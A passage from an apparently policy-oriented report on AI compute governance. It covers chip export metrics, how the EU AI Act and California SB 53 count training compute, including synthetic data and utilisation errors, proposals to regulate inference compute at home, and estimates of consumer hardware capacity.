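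The three cards are a good argument for including bandwidth as well as TPP. TPP puts the RTX 5090 41% above the 5090D, although the two should decode at the same speed for one user. It gives the 5090D and the V2 the same rating, although the 5090D's decode ceiling is a third higher. Reasoning models and agents spend much of their time in decode, so these errors matter more than they did when most concern was about training. Limiting bandwidth also seems to make little difference to ordinary buyers, at least if the 2% loss in games that Expreview reported is typical.

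On balance, a rule meant to cover inference needs both measures, because neither predicts both prefill and decode. It probably needs memory capacity too. In the 40-billion-parameter example, most of the V2's loss came from its smaller capacity, which neither threshold includes. The January rule requires exporters to report capacity, but only for memory inside the chip's package. A graphics card's GDDR chips are outside the package, so that figure would not reflect the difference between 24 and 32 GB.

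Whichever measures are chosen, these ratings describe what a chip can do, not how much it is used. An RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704 whether it is unused or has run continuously for a year. The November rule comes closest to regulating use, because it covers what a data centre provides to its customers, but its threshold still applies to the sum of the chips' ratings. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to a peak of 750,000 TFLOP/s. The rule counts that same capacity for a customer who trains a model at 40% compute utilisation, performing 300,000 TFLOP/s, and for one who runs a lightly loaded chat service at 4%, performing 30,000 TFLOP/s.

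## The EU's rules for reporting training compute

The EU's AI Act sets duties for a model's provider according to how many operations were used to make the model, whereas export controls rate a chip by its potential performance. Most of the operations counted under the Act are ordinary training, but some are inference, because companies also train models on text that other models have written.

The Act says little about how to count training compute. The counting rules are in an annex to the July 2025 text of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission approved the guidelines in draft that month and formally adopted them in November as C(2025) 7719. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026) reports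 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026.

### The 10²³ and 10²⁵ thresholds

The lower threshold is 10²³ FLOP. The Commission generally treats a model trained with more compute than this as "general-purpose" if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The provider must write documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty under certain conditions. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

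The Act itself sets the upper threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Many models small enough for a phone or laptop exceed 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The annex gives estimates for eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, and only Model A is below that threshold. It is the largest of the eight, with 3.8 billion parameters, and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. Model C has 0.6 billion parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP because its provider used 36 trillion tokens. Model A still needs about six times as many operations as Model C to generate a token, so training compute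 is a poor guide to the computing resources a model needs on a device.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the upper threshold unchanged. In the chapter on general-purpose models, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes only a paragraph about codes of practice. The Commission can still adjust the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months, and that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. An internal Commission note had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

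Formal technical standards could eventually give the counting rules more legal weight. However, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), an updated briefing from European Parliament Research.

### When inference counts as training

The Commission defines training compute differently for the two thresholds. For a model without systemic risk, it means only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which is the forward and backward passes that adjust the weights. To decide whether a model exceeds 10²⁵, the provider has to estimate a cumulative total that also includes other work meant to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model). Read literally, these definitions count synthetic data generation towards the upper threshold but not the lower one.

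A computer generating synthetic data does the same prefill and decode as one answering a user. Whether the operations count depends on what the output is for:

| Purpose of the inference | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Private synthetic data that the model trains on | Yes |
| Samples discarded while selecting that data | Yes |
| Synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not be |
| A failed experiment whose data the company discards | Need not be |
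| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Need not be |
| Answers to users after release | No |

If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them to find the ten. If the experiment fails and the company throws away all 100, it doesn't have to count any of that compute.

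The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the scores determine how the first model's weights change. The answers are private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them presumably counts. Developers don't have to count the compute used to train a separate scoring model, or to train a large "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from. They do have to count the compute used to run the teacher when it writes private training data.

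The Commission also excludes recomputed activations from the compute count. During training, a chip can discard the intermediate values from the forward pass to save memory and calculate them again for the backward pass. This recalculation takes extra operations but doesn't change what the model learns.

The annex doesn't settle whether a provider that trains its next model on conversations with users must count the compute that generated the model's replies. The provider used that compute to serve customers, not to improve a model, which is a reason to leave it out. But the rule on private synthetic data has no exception for text first generated for customers. Leaving the compute out seems more sensible, since otherwise a provider with many users could push its next model over the threshold by training on saved chats.

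### How much synthetic data can add

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token and generation takes about two. If private synthetic data makes up the whole training set, and the prompts are short enough to ignore, the cumulative total is:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × model parameters × training tokens + 2 × generator parameters × generated tokens

The annex's Model D has 1.54 billion parameters, the same number as Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its provider trained it on 18 trillion tokens. This took 1.66 × 10²³ FLOP. The table shows the total if another model had written all of those tokens privately:

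| Generator parameters | Tokens generated per token kept | Generation (FLOP) | Cumulative total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 billion | 1 | 5.5 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| 1.54 billion | 10 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| 70 billion | 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 70 billion | 10 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

The model in the last row is small enough to run on a phone but exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, and more than 99% of its compute is inference. It is unlikely to be as capable as other models above the threshold, so the cumulative count probably overstates its risk. The Act lets a provider contest the classification in such a case.

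Publishing the synthetic data would cut the total to 1.7 × 10²³, about 1/150 of the original figure, without changing the model. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That is a good reason to exempt a company that downloads the data, but a weak reason to exempt the company that generated it and knows how much compute that took.

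### Counting from the hardware or the architecture

The Commission allows any method that is accurate enough and describes two. The hardware-based method is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of GPUs or other chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is each chip's theoretical peak in FLOP/s, and U is the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". The result, C, is the training compute in FLOP.

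The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For a large dense transformer, this is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should count only active parameters. Using the total parameter count for Qwen3-30B-A3B would overstate the operations by a factor of about ten.

The formula also leaves out attention. A footnote in the annex allows this if the model has well over a twelfth as many parameters as the context has tokens. Practically every language model meets that condition, since one with 1.54 billion parameters would need a context of over 18 billion tokens to fail it. The Commission probably meant the model's width, not its parameter count. Llama 3 8B needs 34 billion FLOP per token for attention with a context of 128,000 tokens, by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, compared with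 16 billion for the weights. Leaving out attention would therefore give only about a third of the true count for training on texts of that length.

Whichever method a provider chooses, it must document its assumptions and give an estimate that is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30%. The margin is 30% of the reported figure, not the true one. A provider that reports 10²⁵ FLOP may have used between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10²⁵, so its report can be as much as 43% above the true figure or 23% below it.

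All operations count equally, whatever their precision.

### A day of synthetic data on an M1 Pro

Suppose a company uses a laptop with an M1 Pro to generate private training data for 24 hours. It runs Qwen2.5-1.5B with 16-bit weights at 50 tokens per second, the speed that Bi and colleagues measured. Counting operations from the architecture gives:

50 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds = 4.32 million tokens

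4.32 million tokens × 2 × 1.54 billion parameters = 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

For the hardware-based method, the company checks a monitoring tool, sees that the GPU was busy all day and enters 100% as its utilisation. With the chip's measured peak of 4.61 TFLOP/s, the result is:

1 chip × 86,400 seconds × 4.61 trillion FLOP/s × 100% = 4.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

This is 30 times the first figure. With the theoretical peak of 5.2 TFLOP/s, which the formula requires, the result is 34 times too high. If the company used the measured peak, it would have to enter a utilisation between 2.6% and 4.8% to stay within the 30% margin.

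Using the laptop differently would change the operation count but not the hardware-based estimate. With Q4_K_M weights, it would decode 90 tokens per second and perform 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in a day. If it used the 16-bit model to rewrite 1,000-token web pages as 500-token texts, it would process about 8,000 pages a day and perform around 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, because prefill uses much more of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Speculative decoding would add operations for rejected drafts, which would not be included in a count based on the finished text. The monitoring tool would show a busy GPU in every case.

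At 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a day each, laptops would need about 7.5 million device-days to reach 10²³ FLOP, equivalent to a million laptops running for 7.5 days. They would generate 32 trillion tokens in that time. The comparison with 10²³ only gives a sense of scale, because synthetic data counts towards the upper threshold, which would take 750 million device-days. If the company treated busy time as utilisation, it would calculate that it had reached 10²³ FLOP after only 250,000 device-days.

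The 30% margin applies to the whole estimate, so whether the error exceeds it depends on how much other compute the total includes. If 10,000 of these laptops ran for one day to help train Model D, the thirtyfold error would raise the reported total by about 2%. If they ran for 30 days, it would raise the total by 68%, well outside the margin.

### The meaning of "GPU utilisation"

The Commission describes GPU utilisation only as an average percentage. The formula requires compute utilisation, because N × L × H is the number of operations the chips could have performed at their peak. But NVIDIA uses "GPU utilisation" to mean the share of time a GPU is busy, so an engineer who looks it up in a monitoring tool will find the wrong quantity.

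This can happen in ordinary training too. For Enskat and Wiesner's single-sequence runs, entering the tools' readings would have given a count 40 to 100 times the correct one.

The annex's examples don't use measurements. For Model B, an image generator, the Commission multiplies 200,000 GPU-hours by a peak of 300 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, which gives about 10²³ FLOP. The assumed 50% is higher than Enskat and Wiesner's best average, 44%. If the true utilisation is below 35%, an estimate based on 50% falls outside the Commission's error margin.

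The estimate for Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters, looks even more doubtful. The Commission takes 370,000 GPU-hours at 989 TFLOP/s, again assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the architecture-based formula, a model of this size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. The highest number given for any other model in the annex is 36 trillion, and with that many tokens, Model H's utilisation would have been 16%. The GPU-hours may also include other work, such as running a teacher model. In either case, the two methods' results probably differ by far more than 30% for one of the examples that the Commission used to justify its 10²³ threshold.

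Mistakes in utilisation can also make an estimate too low. If a company calculates utilisation from a chip's sparse peak and then multiplies that utilisation by the dense peak, it reports half the compute it actually used.

The formula can also give the wrong total when a provider uses different types of chip. The Commission tells providers to average the chips' peaks, weighted by the number of each type, but doesn't mention weighting the utilisation. For example, one M1 Pro decoding at 3.3% of its measured peak and one RTX 5080 decoding at 1.2% of its 118.8 TFLOP/s peak together perform about 1.6 TFLOP/s. Multiplying their average peak by their unweighted average utilisation gives a combined 2.8 TFLOP/s, which is nearly 80% too high. Applying the formula to each type of chip separately avoids this error.

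### Checking one method against the other

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study of these questions by outside experts, whose views are their own. The study suggests that a regulator could check a provider's declaration by comparing a hardware-based estimate with one based on parameters. This would work well on the M1 Pro, because a thirtyfold difference between the two estimates would immediately show that something was wrong.

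The check fails if the provider calculated its utilisation from a token count, because a false count would produce the same false total twice. Hardware counters would give the regulator an independent figure, but they also count operations on padding and recomputed activations. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass, which raises the count from six to eight FLOP per parameter per token. This 33% overestimate would be within the Commission's margin if it were the only error.

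Erben and colleagues also point out that third parties such as cloud companies could verify compute use without seeing a provider's secrets. A cloud company knows how many chips its customer rented and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by the rental time and the peak rate per chip gives an upper limit on the operations. For training at 40% utilisation, this limit is 2.5 times the true count, which is close enough to be useful, but for the M1 Pro it is 34 times the true count. A company that uses its own laptops also has no cloud provider to confirm the upper limit.

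The architecture-based method is clearly better for estimating the compute used to generate data on consumer devices, if the company logs every token it processes, including prompts and discarded samples. The hardware-based method is still useful as an upper limit. Laptops are hard to inspect, but this matters little for the current thresholds, because no company is likely to assemble 750 million device-days of M1 Pro time when data-centre chips can do the work much faster.

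A more serious problem is that training compute has become a weaker guide to what models can do. Erben and colleagues attribute this partly to synthetic data, to training methods in which a model learns from its own attempts, and to models that reason at length before answering. The cumulative total can include compute used for the first two, but it leaves out the reasoning a model does for users after release. They recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability. If tens of models now exceed 10²⁵, that threshold is too low for this purpose.

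### Integer operations and California's law

The EU's equal-counting rule clearly covers floating-point operations of any precision, but it is less clear about integer operations, because the Act's thresholds are in floating-point operations. If only floating-point operations counted, generating synthetic data with a Q8_0 model would add its full compute to the total on a Mac but very little on an RTX 4090, which probably multiplies the weights as integers. Counting integer operations too is the better reading, because the Commission says that "all operations" count equally and its architecture-based method doesn't depend on the chip.

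California's compute threshold explicitly includes integer operations. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, used the same phrase. That bill also required the compute to cost more than $100 million and set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning.

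| | EU | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 10²³ and 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Unit | floating-point operations | integer or floating-point operations |
| Fine-tuning | included in the cumulative total | included |
| Reinforcement learning | not named in the annex | included |
| Private synthetic data | counts towards 10²⁵ | not mentioned |
| Margin of error | 30% | none given |

Even California's wording is ambiguous for unusual models. For a ternary layer of the kind Krause and colleagues describe, with 500 inputs and 500 outputs, a literal count of floating-point operations gives 2,001. Including integer additions, as California's wording requires, gives up to about 251,500, or twice that if a sign change counts as an integer operation. The architecture-based rule gives 500,000, as it does for any layer of that size.

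Synthetic data could make a larger difference. If a company used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to generate private data and 10²⁴ to train a model on it, the model would be far above the EU's upper threshold. In California, the model's status would depend on whether generating the data was part of "the original training run", which SB 53 doesn't define. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess the law's definitions and recommend whether to update them. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

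## Proposals to apply compute thresholds to inference

The EU and California thresholds exclude the compute a model uses to answer people after release. Some researchers want rules to cover it too, mainly because using more compute to run the same model can now produce better answers.

### Capability bought at run time

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes two uses of extra inference. During training, it can produce material for a later model to learn from. At deployment, it can help answer a request, for example through longer reasoning or many attempts at the same problem.

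AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used search both in training and in play. In training, it searched through possible moves by calling its neural network thousands of times, then trained the network to predict what the search would choose. After 40 days, the network alone had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055, about the level of a professional. With search, which used more compute per move, the same network reached 5,185.

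The EU's cumulative total already includes much of the inference done during training, but none of the inference at deployment. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. He cites an estimate that increasing inference compute tenfold improves performance as much as increasing training compute three- to tenfold. At that rate, 10,000 times more inference would match 81 to 10,000 times more training compute, a range that includes Ord's factor of 1,000. Even at the low end, the model would perform like one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's upper threshold.

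The gains from using more compute for inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude, beyond which more compute doesn't help. Developers have been raising that limit. OpenAI's o3, shown in December 2024, could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

A home computer can supply this much compute for a few tasks. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 21 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. An RTX 5090 running that model at its decode ceiling of 448 tokens per second produces a 500-token answer in about a second. Using 10,000 times as much compute would mean generating 5 million tokens, which takes about three hours, or less if the card runs several attempts at once. It is uncertain whether a model this small would gain as much as Ord's example. But the calculation fits his view of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He expects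 heavy inference to make them less attractive overall, because users have to pay for the compute, but to raise the risk from people who need a strong result on only a few tasks.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU AI Act, the revoked US Executive Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary code, and found that none attaches an obligation to inference compute. That is right for inference that serves users, but calling the EU's rules "silent" is too strong given how they treat synthetic data. Ord also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to account for inference compute. A companion to Ansari's paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), adds that all three jurisdictions rely on companies' self-reported compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them. An inference threshold would therefore need a verification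 system that regulators don't yet have even for training.

### Training compute as a first filter

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues defend training thresholds as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". On this view, the threshold picks out models to evaluate, and the evaluation establishes how dangerous they are. The threshold can miss some capability gains from extra inference compute and still be useful, as long as the evaluators allow for them. Ord comes to a similar conclusion, arguing that models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems are still likely to be above the threshold.

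The disagreement is about models trained with less compute than the threshold, which nobody has to evaluate. If heavy inference can make one of these models dangerous, a threshold based on training compute won't trigger an evaluation.

Pistillo and colleagues list the properties that make training compute convenient to regulate, and inference on a home device lacks most of them. A developer plans a training run and can estimate its compute before it starts, but nobody can predict how much a customer will use a graphics card. Cloud bills can help verify the total after training, but inference on a home device produces no such bills. Training compute also shows that a developer has the money to comply with regulation. OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, whereas the RTX 5090 launched at $1,999.

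One suggestion is to consider the number of operations needed for a single request alongside training compute. Those who suggested it doubt that it is practical, because developers rarely publish the necessary data, new techniques keep making inference more efficient, and less is known about how inference compute relates to capability. Unpublished data is mostly not a problem for models that people run at home, since anyone can look up the number of parameters and layers in a model with open weights. But a regulator can't see how many tokens a home computer processes, a number that a commercial provider would know for its own service.

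Ord suggests two changes that would leave the duties with developers. One is to add a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, for models that have had further training to make use of heavy inference. He admits that this would make the threshold less clear-cut. It would probably also amount to a general threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, since training models to reason at length is now common.

His other suggestion is to regulate according to what a model can do when evaluators give it a large inference budget. This measures capability, which is what matters, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that evaluations are expensive, not standardised and hard for outsiders to verify, and that it is much easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. Even so, this seems the better of the two changes for models that end up on consumer devices, because a laboratory can test a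 model with 10,000 attempts per problem before release, and nobody then has to count the attempts people make at home.

### Three quantities a rule could limit

"Inference compute" can mean three different things in a proposal, and each would require a different party to do the measuring.

| Quantity | Example | Who could measure it at home | What the measurement reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per request | 176 trillion FLOP for 16 attempts at one answer | the inference program | when each request ran, how long it was and which model answered |
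| Total compute of a device or fleet | all operations by one card in a year | inference programs that add up and report their logs | how heavily each person uses AI |
| Installed capacity | a peak of 1,676 TOPS | the manufacturer, importer or retailer | who owns which hardware |

Compute per request is closest to Ord's concern because it reflects how much compute went into one task, but a task is easy to split across several requests. A program that makes 16 attempts at a problem can send them as 16 requests, and an agent that works for a day may make thousands. A limit would need a rule for which requests to count together.

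A threshold on total compute avoids that problem on one device but not across several. The owner of ten computers can divide the work among them, and only someone who collects reports from all ten would know the total.

A limit on installed computing capacity would not require monitoring how the hardware is used. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a similar limit, on the rate at which an AI system can perform inference, along with a cap on the compute that goes into a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international agreements, which include limits from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s and one of 16 H100s. A limit on speed has to specify whether it applies to peak or actual speed. Sixty RTX 5090s reach 10¹⁷ operations per second at their dense 4-bit peak, but about 14,000 are needed if each is decoding a single sequence.

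Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the limit in an agreement falls, the search for hidden hardware would be the first part to fail. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. About 17,000 RTX 5090s at their power limit would also draw 10 megawatts, but if each were in a different home, there would be no large building or cooling system to find.

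Ansari looks at software and is more optimistic, at least about commercial services. He rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in production. Two of these are counting the tokens in every request and counting cached and reasoning tokens separately. Together they provide most of the figures needed to calculate a request's compute. Ansari considered adding a mechanism to account for the draft models used in speculative decoding, but dropped it because no vendor offers one and at most one academic source discusses it.

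These ratings come from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed on five. Ansari does not rate consumer hardware, which he treats as a gap in coverage, and says that a model on a private machine with no network supervisor has "no shared monitoring substrate at all". In his analysis of adversaries, token counting fails against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure. A person with a gaming card also runs models on their own hardware, though on a smaller scale and without intending to avoid oversight.

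For such machines, Ansari proposes governing the hardware instead. But Koopmanschap and Barten's study of hardware controls excludes consumer cards, so neither paper provides a way to measure inference at home.

A law could require the makers of inference programs to build in a counter and send its totals to a regulator. The counter would not need to record any text, but it would show when someone uses a model and for how long. Programs that now work offline would have to connect to the internet to report. Verifying the totals would be more intrusive, because users can edit an open-source program to leave requests out. One remedy is for the chip to certify which program and model it ran, but the NVIDIA technology Ansari cites for this is for data-centre chips.

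Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance and says it is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR would permit it. A register of hardware owners would be less intrusive, but it would include many people who bought a graphics card for games and never run a language model.

### One RTX 5090 for a year

Suppose a regulator knows that someone owns an RTX 5090 and that it ran a language model without a break for a year, or 31.5 million seconds. For one sequence with 4-bit weights, memory bandwidth sets this limit:

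1,792 billion bytes per second × 4 FLOP per byte × 31.5 million seconds = 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The card's dense 4-bit peak sets a much higher one:

1,676 trillion operations per second × 31.5 million seconds = 5.3 × 10²² operations

The second figure is 234 times the first for the same card over the same hours. This ratio equals the card's crossover batch size.

The table extends the speeds measured earlier on the RTX 5090 to a full year, which gives values within the range. The last column uses the EU's upper threshold only for scale, because no rule applies that threshold to this kind of inference.

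| Use of the card | Trillion operations per second | Operations in a year | Cards needed to reach 10²⁵ in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence, as measured by Javat and Kazakov | 2.4 | 7.6 × 10¹⁹ | 130,000 |
| One sequence at full bandwidth | 7.2 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 44,000 |
| 128 short requests, as measured by Knoop and Holtmann | about 200 | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1,600 |
| Dense 4-bit peak | 1,676 | 5.3 × 10²² | 190 |

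A card's peak throughput gives a valid upper limit on the compute it has performed, but the limit is too loose to show whether anyone has crossed a threshold. In theory, 190 cards could have performed 10²⁵ operations, but in ordinary single-user decode they would have performed about 0.1% of that. The EU allows an error of 30% in estimates of training compute, whereas the uncertainty here is more than 200-fold, even without counting uncertainty about how many hours the card was in use. A card that decodes for one hour a day can perform at most 9.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a year.

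Knowing the batch size would narrow the range, but an inference program that reports its batch size may as well report its tokens instead.

### Do American PCs add a third to national capacity?

The difference between peak and attainable compute also affects often-quoted estimates of how much computing power consumers own. In the Stanford policy essay *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues estimate that using the AI chips in American PCs would add 30% to 40% to the country's inference capacity. They propose sending easy questions to small models on people's own machines and hard ones to data centres.

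Their method is to multiply the number of devices by the speed of each:

PCs: 70 million × 150 TOPS = 10.5 billion TOPS

Data centres: 14 million H100-class chips × 2,000 TOPS = 28 billion TOPS

The first total is 37.5% of the second. Both are peak throughput figures, since the calculation has no term for memory bandwidth or utilisation. Dunnmon and colleagues call the 150 TOPS "effective", but they also describe the result as "raw INT8 inference throughput", meaning operations on 8-bit integers.

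Even as a peak, 150 TOPS looks high. The installed base is about 40 million Macs, 20 to 25 million PCs with NVIDIA RTX cards and 10 to 15 million other PCs with neural processors. If the Macs and the PCs with neural processors were rated at about 40 TOPS, like the M4 and Copilot+ PCs, the RTX machines would have to average around 380 TOPS to bring the overall average to 150. An RTX 3090 reaches about 284, assuming its 8-bit rate is half its 4-bit rate. Counting the Macs' graphics cores would somewhat lower the average required of the RTX machines.

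The result is very different when capacity is measured as attainable compute during decode. If the average PC has a memory bandwidth of 200 GB/s and decodes one sequence at a time with 4-bit weights, it performs at most 0.8 trillion operations per second, about 0.5% of 150 TOPS. An H100 NVL reads about 3,900 GB/s and performs about 250 trillion operations per second if it serves 32 sequences at a time with 8-bit weights. Ignoring cache reads, the 70 million PCs would add 1.6% to the data centres' capacity.

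This figure is rough because it assumes an average bandwidth and a batch size. But most of the gap comes from batching, which a laptop with one user can rarely do. PCs compare better in prefill, where they get much closer to their peak throughput. For long prompts with short answers, the Stanford ratio may be roughly right if the 150 TOPS figure is.

The essay's larger claim, that the country could answer two to four times as many queries, depends on the same number. It assumes that the cloud model uses 22 billion active parameters and the local model 3.6 billion, so a local answer takes about a sixth of the operations. If the local machines are fully used, the gain is:

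queries answered, compared with the cloud alone = 1 + local share of capacity × 6.1

A local share of 37.5% gives 3.3 times as many queries, close to the essay's central estimate of about three, while a share of 1.6% gives 1.1 times as many.

The local models are still just as useful to their owners. Dunnmon and colleagues cite a study in which models with fewer than 20 billion parameters correctly answered 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries. That result measures answer quality, which doesn't depend on how many TOPS the country's PCs have.

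### Harm that needs little compute

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the RAND research institute, measured how quickly smaller models have reached given levels of capability. Puri took results for over 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. For each date, he looked at all the models that had passed a given score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

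The method has some weaknesses. Puri acknowledges that developers may tune models to do well on the benchmarks. The percentile also depends on which models people upload, so it could fall because small models became more popular, even if the smallest model able to reach the score stayed the same size. And 35% is well below the leaderboard's best score of 52%. The direction of the trend is still credible, because Puri found similar declines at the other score levels and on each benchmark separately.

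Puri then estimated the compute needed for harmful campaigns, such as disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning fraud. He broke historical cases into separate tasks, such as writing a post or generating an image, and measured each on an NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre card, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He recorded both arithmetic and memory bandwidth, so his results do not treat peak compute as the only limit. A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra could cover most of the estimated range for the campaigns, and ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for every one. Puri himself says it is less certain whether models of this size could carry out all the campaigns successfully.

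One of his cases is a network of automated accounts that posted 50,000 to 100,000 messages about Brexit. At 100 tokens each, 100,000 messages come to 10 million tokens. An RTX 5090 running an 8-billion-parameter model could generate them in a little over six hours, using 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is less than 0.1% of what the card could do in a year of single-user decode. A limit on annual compute low enough to catch this case would also catch almost everyone who regularly uses a local model.

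Puri examined whether regulators could lower the existing compute limits to prevent harmful campaigns, and concluded that this would do a lot of damage. He measured five ordinary workloads, including protein-structure prediction, call-centre transcription and training a recommendation system, and each needed more compute than any of the campaigns. The compute for one typical biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. Any limit low enough to prevent the campaigns would also have blocked the experiment.
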